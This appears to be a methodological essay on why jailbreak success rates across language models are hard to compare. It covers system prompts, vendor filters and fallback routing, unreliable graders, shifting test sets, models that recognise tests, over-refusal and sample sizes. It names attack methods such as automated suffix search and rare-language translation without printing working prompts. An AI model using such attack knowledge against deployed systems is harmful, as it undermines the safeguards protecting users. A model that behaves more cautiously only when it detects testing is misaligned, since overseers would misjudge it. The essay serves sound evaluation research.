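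Counting the best of many tries is reasonable if the concern is a patient attacker. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that even the usual best-case figure can miss part of the danger, because other settings of the same attack succeed on requests where the best setting fails. But a comparison is misleading if the two sides face different numbers of tries, because the side that faces more will look weaker. A bare model that faces ten tries per request, for example, can't be compared with a prompted model that faces one.

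### Different default prompts

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used public benchmark with 100 harmful requests and 100 acceptable ones on matching topics. It fixes the system prompt for each model, which makes its tests repeatable, but it doesn't use the same prompt for every model. Llama 2 got its old safety prompt, which prohibits harmful, unethical or illegal content. Vicuna got two sentences describing a chat with an assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers.

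| JailbreakBench result | Llama 2 7B, safety prompt | Vicuna 13B, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by another language model | 0% | 69% |
| Automated search for text to add to the request | 3% | 80% |
| Well-known jailbreak written by a person | 0% | 90% |
| Hand-written template combined with a random search | 90% | 89% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | Over 60% | 9% |

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chat training. Vicuna's developers built this version on Llama 2's pretrained weights, but the two models also differ in size and system prompt. Llama 2's prompt probably accounts for some of the gap, so attributing all of it to safety training would overstate the training's effect. The prompt may also explain some of Llama 2's refusals of acceptable requests, since Meta stopped recommending it for that reason.

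*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a larger comparison, covering 18 attacks and 33 models. It classifies both system prompts and safety training as "model-level defenses". Its list of models describes how developers trained each one but not the system prompt it ran with. The paper concludes from the large gaps between model families that training data and methods matter far more than size. Any difference in default system prompts would also contribute to those gaps, and readers can't separate its effect from that of training because the paper groups the two together.

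Later papers have handled the problem differently. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) used Vicuna's default prompt and no prompt for Mistral and Llama 3.1, but tested Llama 2 both with its old safety prompt and with none. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) left every model on its default prompt "to ensure fairness". That is a fair way to compare models as their developers ship them, but it doesn't isolate the resistance that comes from the weights, because the default prompts differ.

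Even when every model is given the same system prompt, the prompt may affect some models more than others. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues edited the weights of several chat models to suppress refusal, then tested them with and without system prompts. Llama 2's default prompt substantially reduced attack success on the edited Llama 2 models. On the edited Qwen models, attack success stayed high with both Llama 2's prompt and Qwen's own default, which has no specific safety rules. These models were deliberately damaged, so the result may not apply to ordinary ones.

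### Size, date and developer

A comparison between a small model from one company and a large model from another also compares their training data, safety training and release dates, so it can overstate or understate the effect of size. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within model families. They tested six families, with models from 7 to 70 billion weights. The automated text search succeeded 32.5% of the time against Llama 2 7B and 37.5% against Llama 2 70B. It succeeded 65.5% of the time against Vicuna 7B, so comparing only Vicuna 7B with Llama 2 70B could wrongly suggest that size helps a great deal.

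Release dates matter partly because developers can fix jailbreaks that have become public. HarmBench includes two versions of GPT-3.5, from June and November 2023. On its standard requests, a collection of jailbreaks written by people succeeded 25.9% of the time against the June version and 2.7% against the November one. But plain harmful requests succeeded more often against the November version, 35.0% of the time compared with 16.5%, so which version looks more robust depends on the test.

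Chao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had patched the well-known jailbreak in their benchmark, since it never worked on the GPT models. Old public attacks therefore tend to make new models look more resistant than they are, as do automated attackers of fixed ability. Newer models are also often larger, so some of the apparent benefit of size may be due to the age of the attacks.

### When a filter or another model answers

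HarmBench reports low attack success rates for Anthropic's early Claude models. Mazeika and colleagues warn that the APIs for Claude and Google's Gemini had filters that testers couldn't remove, so outsiders couldn't measure the models' own robustness. As far as they knew, OpenAI's API had no such filters. A gap between Claude and GPT-4 in the HarmBench results could therefore come from better training or from a filter, and a reader who credits the filter's effect to the model will overestimate the model's robustness.

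Fallback routing creates a stranger error, because the answer may come from a different model. In the app, Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Claude Fable 5's filter flagged. If the filter flags a share *f* of the harmful requests in a test, the app's measured rate of harmful answers is

(1 − *f*) × Fable 5's rate on unflagged requests + *f* × Opus 4.8's rate on flagged requests.

Suppose a tester sends 100 requests for help with cyberattacks and the filter flags 80. In the app, Opus 4.8 answers those 80, so it accounts for four-fifths of the score. In the API without a fallback, the 80 count as refusals, even if Fable 5's weights would have complied with every one. Neither score measures Fable 5 alone. API testers can at least correct the second error by counting responses with the safeguard's own refusal code separately.

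Some impressive recent results have the same problem. For Anthropic's September 2026 report, Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 that could serve either attack or defence. The attacker got useful information on only two, both from the second group. But the test included Fable 5.1's safeguards, which another testing company found blocked requests that stated a harmful objective. The result is therefore good evidence about the protected product, but it can't show how often the weights alone would have refused.

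### Attacks tuned to another setup

Chao and colleagues tested the defences in their benchmark by replaying fixed attacks that weren't tuned to the defended systems, which takes little effort. The automated text search succeeded 80% of the time against Vicuna alone, but when they replayed its results against two of the defended versions, the success rate was 3% or 4%. They point out that replaying gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

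An attack tuned on a model without a system prompt can make a prompt look more protective than it is. If the researcher instead tunes the attack with the prompt in place, the bare model will look too robust, and removing the prompt will seem to matter less than it does.

Park and colleagues tuned their attacks to each model's default state, so the attacks may have fit less well once a personality prompt was added. The increases in attack success they found under these prompts are therefore, if anything, underestimates, and some of the decreases may reflect only the poorer fit rather than greater resistance.

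### Graders that disagree

Gao (2026) writes in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* that almost every jailbreak paper relies on software to decide which answers count as harmful, and that researchers rarely check it. The choice of software can reverse a result. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less widely used languages. When they counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, its success rate was 96.0%, the highest of the eight attacks. When a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were, the rate was 2.7%, the lowest of the eight. Of 50 answers from Vicuna that the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back into English.

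Chao and colleagues compared six graders with the majority view of three experts on 300 answers. Searching for refusal phrases matched the experts' view only 56% of the time and flagged 64% of the harmless answers as harmful. Llama Guard, a dedicated safety classifier, missed 61% of the harmful answers. The two best graders, both general language models, matched the experts' view about 90% of the time.

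Even a good grader can distort a comparison if its mistakes differ between the two sides. Let α be the true rate of harmful answers, *h* the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and *w* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

*h*α + *w*(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each give harmful answers half the time. The grader correctly judges about 80% of each model's answers, but the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the grader flags 76% of the first model's harmful answers and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% of the second model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones.

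A safety prompt can easily get too much credit, because it changes the style of a model's answers as well as their content. If the prompt makes the model begin with a warning and then help anyway, a search for refusal phrases may count the answer as a refusal. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, warns about this weakness and reports a less obvious one in HarmBench's own grader. The grader's verdicts on one set of saved answers changed by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it saw the original harmful request or the disguised version.

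The length at which testers cut off a model's answers can also change the measured success rate of jailbreaks. Mazeika and colleagues found that it could shift the rate by up to 30% when success was judged by searching answers for certain phrases. They chose a limit of 512 tokens, while JailbreakBench's default is 150.

### Test sets that change or measure the wrong thing

Some of the requests used to test models are labelled harmful but aren't. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues borrowed included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A model that properly answers such requests looks unsafe. Worse, a safety prompt that makes the model refuse them appears to improve protection when it has only added over-refusal.

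Test sets and prompts also change between reports. For example, Claude Fable 5's consumer app score rose from 98.51% in Anthropic's July 2026 report to 99.54% in the September report. Someone who compared Fable 5's July score with Fable 5.1's September score would conclude that the new model had cut failures by about two-thirds, although the two models' September scores are nearly identical.

The September report contains other changes of this kind. Anthropic replaced its test on influence operations, and the new one counts partial help as harmful. It also removed two tasks from its automated cyberattack test, added seven and upgraded one of the graders. It then reran three older models on the revised cyberattack test alongside Fable 5.1, which is the right remedy. It is safer to compare models within one report where possible, and to treat a score from an earlier report as a result from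 a different test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may have seen a benchmark's requests during training, or it may recognise from the setting that someone is testing it. The first problem is better documented. In one study mentioned earlier, ten safety filters all did worse on new prompts than on public ones. Chao and colleagues published their successful jailbreaks partly so that developers could train against them, so a later model's good score on those jailbreaks may not carry over to others. Mazeika and colleagues reserved most of HarmBench's requests for final testing and forbade developers to tune on them, but they can't enforce that rule on a company that collects text from the whole web.

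It is harder to measure how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. If recognition makes the model more cautious, every test will overstate how well the deployed model resists. The error might also be larger for the bare model, because real customers rarely send a single harmful request with no system prompt, whereas the same request after thousands of words of product instructions looks like ordinary use of an app. The bare model's score would then be inflated more, and the comparison would understate what the prompt adds. This is a conjecture, and Anthropic's published harmless response rates can't confirm or exclude it.

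### How many requests are enough

Many of these studies use 50 harmful requests, so each one accounts for two percentage points of the measured success rate. An attack that fails on all 50 could still have a true success rate of about 6%. Nguyen and colleagues, who used 50, say they don't claim their differences are statistically significant.

The number of requests that a comparison needs depends on the size of the difference. For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation for the number in each condition is

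*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's "power"). Distinguishing a 20% failure rate from a 60% one takes about 20 requests per condition, while distinguishing 2% from 4% takes about 1,140. A study with 50 requests can therefore show that a prompt greatly reduces the failures of a very weak model, but is unlikely to show that a prompt halves the failures of a strong one.

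Interactions take even more data to detect. In the invented example with attack success rates of 80%, 50%, 20% and 2%, about 44 requests per condition would be enough to detect the prompt's 18-point effect on the trained model, but detecting the 12-point interaction between prompt and training would take about 320 in each of the four conditions.

Researchers can often use fewer requests if they send the same ones to both versions, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Sending one request 100 times is not as useful as sending 100 different requests, because it gives a precise rate for that request but no information about others.

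### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would start with one model family at three sizes, each with and without safety training. The versions without safety training should be helpful-only models, since a pretrained model may not follow instructions well enough for a fair test of the prompt. All six models would run with no system prompt, with a safety prompt, and with a neutral prompt of the same length. The neutral prompt is important because Park and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to safety can change attack success a lot.

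That makes 18 configurations. The researchers would test each one with plain harmful requests, fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and acceptable requests on sensitive subjects, with all outside filters off. They should prepare the fixed attacks on a model outside the experiment, so that they aren't tuned against any configuration being tested. They should rework the adaptive attacks for every configuration, with the same number of tries each time. People would check a sample of the grader's decisions in each configuration. Reasoning settings would stay the same throughout, which they didn't in Anthropic's test of Opus 5.

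With 1,140 requests for each of the 72 tests, the experiment would need about 82,000 conversations, plus the extra tries for the adaptive attacks. That is a lot for a university group, but far fewer than the 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's competition.

Published studies already cover parts of this design.

| Study | Part covered | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Three sizes with neither defence, with a prompt, and with prompt and training; human attackers who adapt | Training without the prompt; a neutral prompt of equal length |
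| Lin and colleagues | Pretrained models with and without instructions | Jailbreaks |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Several sizes in six families; one 7B model with and without training against attacks | System prompts as a separate factor |
| Park and colleagues | Finished models with prompts unrelated to safety; fixed attacks | A safety prompt; adaptive attacks |
| Lowet and Kurzeja | Small finished models with no prompt and with safety prompts; fixed and adaptive attacks; over-refusal | A neutral prompt; large models; models without safety training |
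| Anthropic | Four finished models with and without the app's prompt; acceptable requests; filters off | A neutral prompt; attackers who search for jailbreaks; models without safety training |

HarmBench's training comparison shows why a study needs several kinds of attack. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to resist the automated text search and compared it with Zephyr 7B, a similar model with no training to avoid harmful answers. On standard requests, the search succeeded 90.5% of the time against Zephyr and never against the trained model. Plain requests got harmful answers from Zephyr 83% of the time and from the trained model 1% of the time. But when another language model ran the attack, it succeeded 70% of the time against Zephyr and still succeeded 57.5% of the time against the trained model. A researcher who tested only the automated search would have concluded that training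 gave complete protection.

None of the studies in the table compares a safety prompt with a neutral prompt of equal length. None gives explicit safety instructions to a helpful-only model and then tries to jailbreak it, so the interaction between training and instructions under attack remains unmeasured. The studies that varied model size under attack mostly kept the system prompt fixed or didn't report it, so there is also little data on how size and prompt interact.

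Anthropic already has helpful-only versions of its models and an automated attacker that adapts over hundreds of calls. It could fill many of these cells for one model size by running that attacker with the filters off, once with each system prompt. Outside researchers could add the comparison across sizes with an open-weight model family, but they would first have to train the helpful-only versions themselves.
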